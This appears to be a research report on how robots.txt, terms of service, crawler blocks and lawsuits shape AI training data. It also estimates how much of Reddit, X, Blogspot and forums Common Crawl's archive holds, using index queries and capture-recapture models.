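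Terms of service restricted far more text than robots.txt did. In C4, 45 percent of tokens came from sites whose terms limited crawling or AI use, while robots.txt restricted about 5 percent. A crawler can read robots.txt automatically, but terms of service are legal prose, and most crawlers ignore them.

In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched robots.txt from the million websites that Chrome users visit most and found that 9.5 percent barred CCBot completely. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 13.3 percent, which counts tokens from C4's largest domains rather than websites. Popular sites are more likely to have such rules. OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, was barred from 10.6 percent of the million sites but from 25.2 percent of the top thousand.

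### Refusals that robots.txt does not show

Some sites allow CCBot in robots.txt but refuse its requests. In *Web Crawl Refusals*, Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025) looked for such sites in the November and December 2023 crawl. They excluded sites that barred CCBot in robots.txt and collected the replies that contained an error instead of a page. They then wrote 147 text patterns to tell deliberate refusals from ordinary faults. One pattern matched the message that a site "is using a security service to protect itself from online attacks".

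About 800,000 sites, or 1.68 percent of those in the crawl, sent an explicit refusal. Around 80 percent of them refused every request. The number of sites that block the crawler is probably higher, because a server can also block it by returning a vague error or not replying.

Most of the refusals came from very few decisions. A security program called ModSecurity accounted for 70 percent of the refusing domains, and 92 percent of those were on servers of one hosting group, Newfold Digital, which blocks CCBot. A single rule at Newfold kept the crawler out of more than half a million sites. The owner of a small forum hosted there might want it archived and never learn that the host blocks the crawler.

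The study predates the recent growth in AI crawling. Ansar and colleagues expect refusals to have increased since then, partly because Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, later introduced tools for blocking AI bots and classifies CCBot as an AI bot.

### Whether blocking shifts the politics of the text

If some kinds of site block crawlers more than others, the text that remains will be skewed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political leaning and accuracy:

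| News outlets | Share that bar GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

They found a similar pattern when they measured politics by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared a domain's links on Twitter, using earlier data for 15,200 domains. Of the domains with a mixed audience, 18.5 percent barred GPTBot, compared with about 7 percent of strongly partisan domains on either side. The results for CCBot were similar. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the two groups barred CCBot at almost the same rate, 2.6 and 3.0 percent.

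It is less clear how much this has changed the training text. In FineWeb, the larger dataset that FineWeb-Edu is drawn from, the share of tokens from strongly partisan domains rose from 27.7 percent in 2020 to 31.0 percent in 2025, a relative increase of about 12 percent. But the paper's discussion gives increases of 54.6 percent for the left and 43.5 percent for the right between the periods before and after 2023. The periods differ, but that hardly explains such a large gap. The smaller increase is easier to trust because the paper gives the shares used to calculate it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the rise. Partisan sites may have published more, or Common Crawl may have picked different pages.

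They also tested whether the text had become less educational, but the share of FineWeb that passed the threshold for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterwards. So a large withdrawal of good sources does not necessarily lower a dataset's average score.

The political findings are mainly about publishers, who write their own articles. When a forum's owner blocks crawlers, the block covers everyone who posts there, whatever their politics, so the effect of closing Reddit to crawlers depends on who posts on Reddit.

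### Whether the rules bind anyone

CCBot obeys robots.txt by choice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies that found that CCBot, like crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, followed sites' stated rules. A robots.txt file on its own has little force in US law. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York held, in the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI, that crawling a site in breach of robots.txt does not violate the ban in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) on bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. Sookman (2025) describes this as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation.

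Reddit made other legal arguments when it sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a California state court on June 4, 2025. In the suit, Reddit accuses Anthropic of scraping the site to train Claude, in breach of its user agreement. Fortune (2025) reported Reddit's claim that Anthropic had trained on users' personal data without asking for their consent. Anthropic disagreed and said it would defend itself "vigorously".

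So far the two sides have mostly argued over whether this is a copyright case. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect the same rights, unless a claim contains an extra element, such as a broken promise. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, explains that this matters because fair use, which has helped AI companies in cases about books, is a defence against copyright claims but not contract claims. Reddit would also be in a weaker position under copyright law because its users own the copyright in their posts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* quotes an outside lawyer, Vivek Jayaram, who thought Reddit wanted to avoid a pure copyright fight because "those claims are harder to prove".

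Anthropic had the case moved to federal court in July 2025, and the federal court sent it back on March 30, 2026. According to *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the judge found an extra element in all five of Reddit's claims. The order also states that the user agreement binds Anthropic. But Rijo notes that this statement rests on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits, and that the order decides only which court hears the case.

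Anthropic then asked the state court to dismiss the claims. The two sides argued for nearly two hours on August 12, 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about users' privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule.

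The second suit concerns Reddit text taken from Google. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in New York on October 22, names the AI search company Perplexity and the scraping services SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. It alleges that the services disguised their bots as ordinary people and opened almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit says Perplexity bought such data from at least one of the services, and Perplexity's citations of Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

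In late July 2026 the judge let most of the case proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, which sets tests that people pass and bots usually fail. The defendants argued that SearchGuard can't count as a lock if any person can read the same page. The judge disagreed and compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. Robots.txt has no such mechanism, so a crawler that ignores the file still receives the page.

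The same judge dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition because copyright law overrides them. The federal judge in California had found that copyright law did not override claims with the same names against Anthropic. The alleged facts differ, but the contrast suggests that Reddit cannot count on its state-law claims surviving. Masnick (2026) reported in July that a judge had dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi but allowed Google to file again. The Reddit case continues, and Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reports that Perplexity has given up trying to hire a law firm that once represented Reddit.

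Common Crawl is not a defendant in either of Reddit's suits, but the Anthropic case could affect it. If courts decide that a site's terms bind crawlers that merely visit it, obeying robots.txt will no longer be enough, and the restricted share of C4 will be closer to 45 percent than to 5.

### Payment, privacy and the open web

Reddit argues that companies worth billions should not take its users' conversations without permission or payment. It says in its complaint that licences come with "guardrails" that protect users. According to TechSpot, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued that companies now use search crawlers to collect information for profit, which is far from what those crawlers used to do.

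The privacy argument is stronger than the payment argument. The New York judge took seriously the claim that people write more openly about addiction, trauma or fertility because they can delete their posts later. A licence can require the buyer to delete its copies of those posts too. Common Crawl can't require that of everyone who has downloaded its files, so Reddit has a reason to exclude even a well-meaning archive.

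Critics reply that Reddit is charging for something other people wrote. Reece objected that platforms make these decisions regardless of what the people who wrote the content may want. SerpApi's chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, said in a 2026 press release that millions of people had posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith", though his company has an obvious interest in the outcome. Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt and has no such stake, argues in *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that barriers meant to make AI companies pay also lock out everyone else.

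Reddit's treatment of the Internet Archive supports Masnick's point, since a non-profit library lost access because of what AI companies had done with its copies. The rules also disadvantage those who follow them the most. Google and OpenAI have licences, and Reddit accuses Anthropic and Perplexity of taking the text without one, while developers who rely on Common Crawl get only what CCBot collected before the block. Reece had followed robots.txt because it "seemed like the right thing to do", but after Reddit's change he was "less sure".

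## Counting discussion pages in the archive

Common Crawl publishes an index of every capture, so anyone can count the Reddit pages CCBot collected before the block. Apparently nobody has published a count for all of reddit.com. Exact counts exist for one subreddit and several other platforms, and the crawler's limits give a rough ceiling for Reddit. If the limits of 2022 still applied in early 2023, a single crawl held less than 1 percent of the posts Reddit users wrote in a month.

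### Querying the index

The easiest way to count is to pick a crawl on Common Crawl's search page and enter an address ending in an asterisk, which matches anything that follows. Skeptric's tutorial *Searching 100 Billion Webpages Pages With Capture Index* (2020) does this for r/dataisbeautiful, a subreddit where people post charts. The spring 2020 crawl returned 43 results.

Some results are not threads. Skeptric lists ten rows for r/dataisbeautiful from that crawl and the one before it: seven threads, two pages that each open at a single comment, and one redirect. CCBot fetched one of the comment pages, from a July 2019 chart contest, in April 2020. A search for Reddit's homepage in the following crawl returned four copies from three days in May, plus a fifth row from the crawler's requests for robots.txt files.

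Such rows matter more now that Reddit bars Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. CCBot still has to fetch robots.txt to check whether it may crawl the site, so a careless search can return results for reddit.com from a crawl that holds no threads. Replying to Sam (2024) in *Feature suggestion*, Nagel warned that parts of the index also list sites that barred the crawler, redirected it or returned an error.

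A count for a whole platform needs a database query. This one counts Reddit's thread and comment pages in the crawl of May 2024, weeks before the block:

```
SELECT url_host_name,
       count(*) AS captures,
       count(DISTINCT url) AS addresses
FROM ccindex
WHERE crawl = 'CC-MAIN-2024-22'
  AND subset = 'warc'
  AND fetch_status = 200
  AND url_host_registered_domain = 'reddit.com'
  AND url LIKE '%/comments/%'
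GROUP BY url_host_name
```

The `subset` line leaves out robots.txt files and diagnostic records, and the `fetch_status` line keeps only successfully fetched pages. The query groups results by host, so www.reddit.com and old.reddit.com get separate rows.

The query counts captures and addresses separately because the crawler sometimes fetches an address twice in one crawl. These duplicates used to be more common. In *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries* (2017), Henry Thompson asked why an early 2014 crawl had 2.64 billion pages but only 1.72 billion addresses, and Nagel explained that an address fetched twice counts as two pages. In December 2025, by contrast, the archive's 273,565 YouTube captures came from 271,642 addresses.

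Queries like this take little time and money. Morris (2024), in *Query for all domain names in .com tld*, searched one crawl for every .com domain with a successfully fetched homepage and found 9.4 million in 17 seconds. In *The April 2026 web, by the numbers*, davanstrien counted all 2.19 billion captures in a crawl by domain, language and file type in a few minutes, for a few cents.

Running the query may not be necessary. In *List of root domains?*, a mailing-list thread about a 2017 crawl, Nagel pointed to bulk files with the number of captures for every host and domain. Common Crawl's statistics page shows only the 500 domains with the most captures in the latest crawl, so a reader who wants Reddit's figures from before and after June 2024 has to get them from files like these or from the index.

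A list of 74.9 billion web addresses on Hugging Face includes 1,395,461,675 from reddit.com, more than from any other domain, but this count doesn't show how many Reddit pages Common Crawl holds. The list's compiler merged 43 crawls with 62 other datasets, including bulk copies of Reddit's posts and comments. Many of the Reddit addresses could come from those copies, and the list has no column showing which ones do.

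### Reddit's volume and the host limit

Under the limits Nagel gave for 2022, the crawler could take at most 150,000 pages from one host. If it spent all of those on different threads from January 2023, one crawl would hold 0.42 percent of the 36,090,931 posts that *Digital Gatekeepers* counted for that month. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Held | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
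| One host, all captures are different January threads | 150,000 posts | 36.1 million | 0.42% |
| Two hosts, no thread captured on both | 300,000 posts | 36.1 million | 0.83% |
| One host, average threads, all comments displayed | 1.05 million comments | 253.6 million | 0.42% |
| One host, threads with 100 comments, all displayed | 15 million comments | 253.6 million | 5.9% |
| One host, threads with 100 comments, 36.7% displayed | 5.5 million comments | 253.6 million | 2.2% |
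| One host, one crawl, compared with posts from all years | 150,000 posts | 2 billion | 0.0075% |
| One host, 100 crawls without repeats | 15 million posts | 2 billion | 0.75% |

The limit resets with each crawl, but failed requests could keep the number of captures below it. In Nagel's figures for a whole crawl, about one in four requests failed. If requests for Reddit pages failed at the same rate, 150,000 selected addresses would yield 112,500 captures, or 0.31 percent of the month's posts.

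Reddit's two main hosts double the ceiling only if the crawler never captures the same thread from both. More hosts also don't guarantee more captures. YouTube had 11 hosts in the December 2025 crawl but averaged fewer than 25,000 captures per host.

Comments are harder to estimate, because a thread page can contain hundreds of them or none. Reddit averaged seven comments per post in January 2023, but the crawler favours pages with many links, and those are probably busier than average. If the captured threads had 100 comments each, the archive's share of comments would be 14 times its share of posts. But the captured pages would not include all of those comments. Researchers who collected r/worldnews threads without logging in got 36.7 percent of the comments, and at that rate the archive's share of comments would fall from 5.9 to 2.2 percent. Pages that open at a single comment would reduce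 it further. Two of the nine successful captures that Skeptric printed were pages of this kind, but nine are too few to establish a rate.

The limit on page size probably matters much less. The largest r/dataisbeautiful thread in Skeptric's rows is 95,956 bytes compressed. Reddit's homepage, captured three months later, expanded about 5.8-fold when decompressed. At that ratio the thread would be about 560,000 bytes, just over half the 1-mebibyte limit then in force. A thread with thousands of visible comments could still exceed the limit. According to Common Crawl, the index has marked cut-off pages since the November 2019 crawl, so these can be counted too.

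The estimate of 0.42 percent is also too high in one respect, because it assumes that every captured thread dates from January 2023, although the crawl could also capture threads from any earlier year. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026) analysed a collection of 2 billion Reddit posts, which its researchers warn may be incomplete. A crawl with 150,000 threads would hold at most 0.0075 percent of that collection, or about one post in 13,000.

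The archive can accumulate more threads over successive crawls. Common Crawl finished its 100th crawl in May 2024. If each of the 100 had taken 150,000 new threads from one Reddit host, they would hold 15 million, or 0.75 percent of the 2 billion posts. With two hosts, the figure would be 1.5 percent. Repeats would lower both figures, possibly by half, because about half of the addresses in a typical crawl have appeared before.

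But earlier crawls may have had higher limits. In a 2017 crawl, the parenting forum diaperswappers.com had 592,719 captures on two hosts, according to Nagel's figures in *List of root domains?*. At least one host therefore had more than 296,000 captures, almost twice the 2022 limit. If Reddit had 600,000 captures in each of 100 crawls, all of different threads, the total would be 60 million, or 3 percent of posts. This estimate is generous for the whole period, but it isn't an upper limit, because Reddit could have had even more captures in the early crawls.

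The host limit restricted Reddit far more than the domain limit did. The top domain limit of 35 million pages was enough for 97 percent of the threads Reddit users started in January 2023. Storing every thread and every comment's own address would have taken up 9 percent of the 3.1 billion pages in Common Crawl's May and June 2023 crawl, or 29 percent of its 1 billion new addresses. Most of those pages would have repeated text already in the thread pages.

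### The largest domains in December 2025

Common Crawl's table for December 2025 lists the 500 domains with the most captures, out of a crawl of about 2.17 billion pages. Blogspot is first, with almost 1 percent of the whole crawl. These are some of the platforms in the table on which people publish or discuss things:

| Domain | Type of site | Captures | Hosts | Captures per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
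| blogspot.com | Blogs | 19,366,654 | 243,824 | 79 |
| ning.com | Small social networks | 552,224 | 653 | 846 |
| youtube.com | Video | 273,565 | 11 | 24,870 |
| substack.com | Newsletters | 266,305 | 41,284 | 6 |
| livejournal.com | Blogs | 148,677 | 2,137 | 70 |
| gamer.com.tw | Taiwanese gaming community | 119,278 | 15 | 7,952 |
| t.me | Public Telegram pages | 90,594 | 2 | 45,297 |
| habr.com | Russian technology community | 90,028 | 19 | 4,738 |

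Reddit, Facebook, X, Quora, Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow are missing from the table. The last domain listed, the Ukrainian news site lb.ua, has 77,909 captures, so each of the six has at most that many and possibly none. That is less than one page in 27,000 of the crawl, and Blogspot has at least 248 times as many captures as any of them. The number of Reddit threads should be close to zero, since CCBot obeys robots.txt.

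The host limit alone would not explain Reddit's absence. Two hosts with 150,000 captures each would have put reddit.com in about 72nd place, just ahead of the Russian portal mail.ru. The table doesn't show whether the limit of 150,000 still applies. Its highest average per host, 97,098 captures for finalsite.net's single host, would fit either that limit or a new one of 100,000.

WordPress.com is also missing, which is more surprising because it gives each blog its own subdomain, as Blogspot does. A platform can therefore be almost absent even when its structure suits the crawler. Possible reasons include a robots.txt rule that applies to all its blogs, software that blocks bots, and a change in how Common Crawl ranks or counts its subdomains.

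Blogspot has many captures, but they cover only a minority of its blogs. The crawl took pages from 243,824 Blogspot hosts, about half the limit of 500,000 subdomains and about 5 percent of the 5.2 million that Common Crawl knew of in 2021. Many of those 5.2 million blogs are probably abandoned, so the crawl could cover a higher share of the active ones. With an average of 79 captures per host, it could contain all of a small blog but only a sample of one that has run for 15 years.

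*Digital Gatekeepers* uses a nearly complete collection of the tweets posted on X, then called Twitter, in one 24-hour period in September 2022, 374,937,971 in all. If every possible X capture in the December 2025 crawl contained a different tweet from that day, the crawl would hold 0.02 percent of the day's tweets. About 80 percent of the tweets were retweets, quotes or replies. As a share of the remaining 75 million or so original tweets, the maximum is 0.1 percent. A capture can display several tweets, but even with 20 on every page, the crawl would hold at most 0.4 percent of the day's total.

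Platforms are missing from the table for different reasons. In a reply to Nayak (2025), *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl*, Greg Lindahl said that CCBot also doesn't crawl publishers that have sent Common Crawl legal letters, which outsiders can't see. Tom Morris noted in the same thread that Common Crawl's saved robots.txt files go back to 2016, so a researcher can check whether a drop in a platform's captures coincided with a new rule.

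### Forums, and the problem of choosing a sample

Some traditional forums are well represented in the archive. A 2017 crawl held 592,719 captures from diaperswappers.com, more than the 434,253 from the technology news site Engadget. The Washington Post (2023) ranked websites by how much text they supplied to C4, the dataset Google made from an April 2019 crawl. The forum of the Apple news site MacRumors was among the ten largest technology sites. Wowhead.com, which the Post describes as a forum for World of Warcraft players, ranked 181st overall, and the message board 4chan ranked 4,339,889th.

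These rankings show that the crawler reached the forums. Google filtered the text before the Post counted it, so a forum could rank low even if the crawler had captured it. The rankings also don't include how much people had written on each forum, so the diaperswappers.com captures could be most of that forum's pages or a small part of them.

Researchers who want an average for all forums will also overestimate coverage if they take their list of forums from Common Crawl, because the list will leave out forums it has never captured. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) measured a similar error with Slovak websites by drawing a sample from the national registry of .sk domains and checking which sites were also on a list made from Common Crawl. Sites that barred CCBot were 2.75 percent of those missing from the list but only 0.35 percent of those on it. A fair sample of forums would also need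 an outside source, such as a registry or a directory of forums.

A crawl can resemble the web as a whole and still lack the largest discussion sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took a billion tokens from the September 2025 crawl and compared the pages' languages and subject categories with those of the wider web. The mix was similar, except that adult content was underrepresented and German pages were overrepresented. But the categories were broad, so pages from thousands of small sites could make up for a missing large one. Visokay and colleagues found that the most central domains, which include many of the web's platforms, supplied only 2.7 percent of the pages with enough text to analyse in August 2026, while the two least central groups supplied 70.5 percent.

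### Why one crawl's count is too low

In a July 2026 post, Common Crawl used its own website to show how many pages a count from the latest crawl can miss. Its crawler had a growing list of the site's pages marked as fresh enough not to fetch again, and each crawl fetched far fewer pages than were on that list.

Common Crawl calls these pages "fetched" in CrawlDB and treats their number as an estimate of how many fresh pages it holds from a site. The number is available only in a test version of its host index. For a forum that still lets CCBot in, it would be a better starting point than a single crawl. It could be misleading for Reddit, because it depends on which pages the crawler counts as fresh, and CCBot can no longer check the threads. For Reddit, it is safer to combine the indexes of all crawls and count each thread once.

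That would give the number of a site's pages in the archive, which could be divided by the total in its sitemap to find the share captured. For sites without an accurate sitemap, Common Crawl suggests a statistical model that doesn't need a list of pages.

### Estimating what the crawler could have drawn

Paris and colleagues base their model on a method biologists use to count fish. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and returns them to the lake. If half of the next catch has marks, the first catch was about half of the population. Paris and colleagues treat the pages in one crawl as the marked fish and look for them in later crawls. Because web pages also disappear, the model has to distinguish pages that no longer exist from pages the crawler skipped.

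In its simple version, the share of one crawl's pages that appears again *t* crawls later depends only on coverage per crawl, *c*, and survival between crawls, *α*:

g(t) = c × α^t

Suppose a forum always has 1,000 pages, each crawl takes half of them at random, and 10 percent are replaced between crawls. The first crawl takes 500 pages. By the second crawl, 450 of those still exist and the crawler takes 225 of them again, or 45 percent of the first crawl. By the third, 405 still exist and the crawler takes about 202 of them, or 40.5 percent of the first crawl.

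Someone who knows only these overlaps can work out the survival rate and coverage. Dividing 0.405 by 0.45 gives a survival rate of 0.9, and dividing 0.45 by 0.9 gives coverage of 0.5. Since each crawl has 500 pages, the forum must have 1,000.

The example also shows how much a single crawl understates the archive. The second crawl adds 275 pages missing from the first, and the third adds about 174 more. The archive then holds 949 different pages, of which about 826 still exist on the forum. It therefore covers 83 percent of the current forum, while the latest crawl alone covers 50 percent.

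The simple formula assumes that every page has the same chance of being captured. Suppose instead that 200 of the 1,000 pages are permanent and the crawler captures them every time, while the other 800 behave as before. Each crawl now captures 600 pages, the 200 permanent ones and 400 of the others. The overlap is 63.3 percent after one crawl and 60.3 percent after two. The simple formula then gives coverage of 66 percent and a forum of about 900 pages, when the true values are 60 percent and 1,000. It overestimates coverage because the 200 permanent pages appear in every crawl and raise the overlap.

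Paris and colleagues check for this by also fitting the model to the total number of different items found over several crawls. If all items had the same chance, both methods would give the same coverage and survival. For the domains in 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025 they did not, so Paris and colleagues added a core, whose share they call *κ*:

g(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × c × α^t

They fitted this version to Common Crawl's domains and to the pages of the German Academic Web, an archive that crawls university and research sites twice a year:

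| Archive | Unit | Core, κ | Survival, α | Coverage, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Domains | about 0.4 | not given as a single value | about 0.78 |
| German Academic Web | Pages | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The estimate of the core's size may be slightly off. In the formula, the overlap eventually falls to *κ*, the core's share of everything available, which would be 20 percent in the forum example. But the 200 core pages are a third of each 600-page crawl, so the overlap can't fall below 33 percent. If the 0.4 for Common Crawl is the core's share of a crawl, the core's share of all available domains would be about 0.34. The general result would change little, since a large group of domains would still appear in every crawl and the rest in only some.

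None of these values gives Reddit's coverage, because reddit.com counts as captured if a crawl holds even one of its pages. Fitting the model to Reddit's individual pages would fix that, but the model still couldn't account for pages the crawler has no chance of finding. Suppose the simple version of the example forum had another 100,000 threads, so deep that the crawler never found them. The overlaps between crawls would be the same, so the model would still estimate 1,000 pages and 50 percent coverage, although the true coverage would be 0.5 percent. The model measures how thoroughly the crawler samples the pages it might choose, and on a large platform most threads may not be among them.

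A better method is possible for Reddit because each thread's address contains its identification code. The thread about cycling through central London in Skeptric's results has the code dp5tda, for example, and Pushshift lists posts by the same codes. A researcher could collect every Reddit thread address from the indexes of all crawls, remove duplicate codes and compare the rest with Pushshift's nearly complete list. This would give the share of posts from each month and subreddit that Common Crawl captured, with the threads its crawler never found included in the total. Comments would take more work, since the index doesn't record which ones a thread page displays. The researcher would have to open the captures, or a random sample of them, and count the comments.

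### Estimates by platform

In this table, a count comes directly from Common Crawl's index or statistics. A ceiling is the most that a limit or the December 2025 table allows, and the true figure may be far lower. A scenario also depends on assumptions about years whose limits are unknown.

| Platform and period | Captures | Volume | Estimated coverage | Basis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
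| Reddit, one crawl in early 2023 | Up to 150,000 per host | 36.1 million posts in January 2023 | Up to 0.4% of the month's posts, or 0.8% with two hosts | Ceiling; moderate, as the limit dates from 2022 |
| Reddit comments, same crawl | Up to 150,000 threads on one host | 253.6 million comments in January 2023 | 0.4% to 6% if every capture is a January thread | Scenario; low, as it depends on thread length |
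| Reddit, 100 crawls to May 2024 | 15 to 60 million threads | At least 2 billion posts | 0.75% to 3%, less any repeats | Scenario; low, as early limits are unknown |
| Reddit, December 2025 | Up to 77,909 | No recent total | Close to zero for threads started since the block | Ceiling plus robots.txt; high |
| r/dataisbeautiful, spring 2020 | 43 results | Not known | Cannot be calculated | Count; high |
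| X, December 2025 | Up to 77,909 | 374.9 million tweets in one day of 2022 | Up to 0.02% of one day, at one tweet per page | Ceiling; high that coverage is tiny |
| Facebook, Quora, Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow, December 2025 | Up to 77,909 each | No comparable total | Cannot be calculated | Ceiling on captures only; high |
| Blogspot, December 2025 | 19.4 million | 5.2 million known blogs in 2021 | About 5% of blogs; share of posts unknown | Count; moderate, as the dates differ |
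| YouTube, December 2025 | 273,565 | Not known | Cannot be calculated | Count; high |
| LiveJournal, December 2025 | 148,677 | Not known | Cannot be calculated | Count; high |
| diaperswappers.com, spring 2017 | 592,719 | Not known | Cannot be calculated | Count; high |

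## Who writes on these platforms, and which posts a partial sample keeps

Common Crawl's few hundred thousand Reddit threads are a tiny share of the site, and they may give a distorted picture of it because they weren't chosen at random. Pollsters can describe a whole country from a few thousand people because they choose those people at random, or nearly so. Reddit's users also differ from the wider public, so even a perfect copy of the site would over-represent some people.

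### Who uses Reddit, Facebook and X

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,511 US adults. A quarter of them use Reddit, one percentage point fewer than in 2025 (Bonnett 2026, *Americans Use YouTube More Than Any Other Social Media*). In 2021 the figure was 18 percent (Gottfried and Park 2025, *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*).

The table gives the percentage of each group who told Pew Research Center in 2026 that they ever use a platform:

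| US adults | Reddit | Facebook | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 70 | 18 |
| Aged 18–29 | 40 | 69 | 31 |
| Aged 30–49 | 35 | 78 | 20 |
| Aged 50–64 | 18 | 71 | 17 |
| Aged 65 and over | 6 | 59 | 7 |
| Men | 27 | 63 | 23 |
| Women | 23 | 77 | 14 |
| White | 25 | 71 | 16 |
| Hispanic | 19 | 70 | 20 |
| Black | 26 | 68 | 25 |
| Asian | 43 | 70 | 27 |
| High school or less | 12 | 67 | 14 |
| Some college | 27 | 74 | 20 |
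| College graduates | 36 | 70 | 22 |
| Rural | 16 | 76 | 14 |
| Republican or leaning Republican | 20 | 74 | 20 |
| Democratic or leaning Democratic | 32 | 68 | 19 |

Reddit use varies most with age and education. College graduates are three times as likely to use it as people who never went to college. Men are only slightly more likely to use it than women, and make up about 54 percent of its US users if the population has equal numbers of each. In the 2026 figures, white adults use Reddit at exactly the national rate and Asian adults use it far more. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common description of Reddit as young, male, white and educated, but these figures don't support "white".

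Facebook's users are much closer to the general population in race and education, and more of them are women. An archive without Facebook therefore loses many older, rural and less educated writers whom Reddit could not replace. Gottfried and Park found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use X in 2023 (26 versus 20 percent) but less likely in 2025 (19 versus 24 percent). The politics of an archive's tweets could therefore depend on when the crawler captured them.

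If the two parties have about equal numbers of supporters, roughly six in ten of Reddit's partisan US users are Democrats. If both groups also write equally often, blocking crawlers from Reddit would remove more writing by Democrats than by Republicans.

Much online conversation takes place in groups that CCBot can't access. *Online Community and Connection in America* (Anderson, 2026) reports that nearly four in ten US adults, and about half of those under 30, belong to an online community, such as a Facebook group, a video game or a fan forum on Reddit.

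These surveys cover only US adults, so they can't show how many of Reddit's users live in other countries. They also count people who read Reddit but never post.

### How few people write much of the text

Gaffney and Matias (2018) randomly sampled 7,400 Reddit accounts active between 2006 and February 2016 for *Caveat emptor, computational social science*, a study of gaps in Pushshift's data. The accounts averaged 6.8 posts and 96.6 comments, but a small number of users had written much of the total.

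Gaffney and Matias don't give those users' share, but their other figures imply a minimum. They calculated that 0.043 percent of all comments were missing from the data, and that about 2 percent of accounts had at least a 50 percent chance of missing one. They estimated this chance by multiplying an account's number of comments by the missing rate, so an account needed about 1,160 comments to reach 50 percent. If 2 percent of accounts wrote at least that many each, they contributed at least 23 of the average 96.6 comments per account, or about a quarter of the total. By the same calculation, 2.6 percent of accounts wrote at least 29 percent of the posts. The true shares are probably higher, because many heavy users probably wrote far more than the minimum.

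A survey of users can therefore give a wrong picture of who wrote the text. If the most prolific 2 percent are older or angrier than other users, much of the text a model is trained on comes from older or angrier people. The identities of prolific users are hard to study because people use pseudonyms and delete accounts. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) cites an estimate that about 25 percent of comments come from accounts that no longer exist.

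Thread-starting can be less concentrated among a few users. Dai and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts in r/ChatGPT, a subreddit about OpenAI's chatbot, and found 89,346 authors, or about 1.5 posts each. They excluded deleted posts and posts with very few words or comments.

### Why a sample can differ from the whole

Suppose a subreddit has 100 popular threads and 900 quiet ones, and a crawler takes 20 percent of the popular threads and 1 percent of the quiet ones. It gets 20 popular threads and 9 quiet ones, so popular threads are 10 percent of the subreddit but 69 percent of the sample. If the crawler doubles both rates, both counts double and the share is still 69 percent.

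More generally, if a kind of thread makes up a fraction *p* of the whole, and the crawler is *s* times as likely to take it as any other thread, its share of the sample is

p × s / (p × s + 1 − p)

The formula doesn't include the sample's size, so a larger archive is no more representative unless *s* moves closer to 1. *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (Poudel and Weninger, 2024) gives the example of Twitter's free data feed, which supplied at most 1 percent of all tweets. An earlier study found that it contained over 90 percent of tweets tagged with a location.

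Even random selection would lose many small communities. If a crawl held a random 0.42 percent of the posts from January 2023, a subreddit with 10 posts that month would have a 4 percent chance of appearing. A subreddit with 100 posts, close to the average, would have a 34 percent chance. A subreddit with 1,000 posts would almost certainly appear, but typically with only about four of its posts.

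### What Google shows of Reddit and Twitter

Nobody appears to have compared Common Crawl's Reddit pages with a near-complete archive to see which posts it keeps. Poudel and Weninger made this kind of comparison for Google's search results, to find out whether they could replace the free data access that Reddit and Twitter ended in 2023. They compared the Reddit results with Pushshift's data for January 2023, and the Twitter results with 14.6 million tweets from spring 2020 that contained one of seven hashtags about COVID-19.

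Google doesn't list all the Reddit pages it holds, so Poudel and Weninger searched for individual words. They ranked the words on Reddit by how many posts and comments contained them, then picked 1,000 spread evenly from common to rare. They searched reddit.com for each word on each day of January, with Google's adult-content filter off. Most searches returned at most 100 results. They collected 1,296,958 results, mostly links to whole threads. If none were repeats, that equals 3.6 percent of the month's posts. A similar search of Twitter found 70,018 tweets, or 0.5 percent of the Twitter collection.

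The posts Google returned were much more popular than usual:

| Measure | All posts, median | Google, median | All posts, mean | Google, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of Reddit post | 1 | 21 | 49 | 551 |
| Followers of tweet's author | 873 | 21,547 | 63,250 | 544,935 |

A Reddit post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. New posts start at 1, and a typical post also ends at 1. Popular posts were more likely to appear in Google's results, but they didn't rank higher there.

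To compare vocabulary, Poudel and Weninger ranked words by frequency in each collection and used a measure called rank turbulence divergence. For a word with ranks r₁ and r₂, the difference is

|1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α|^(1/(α + 1))

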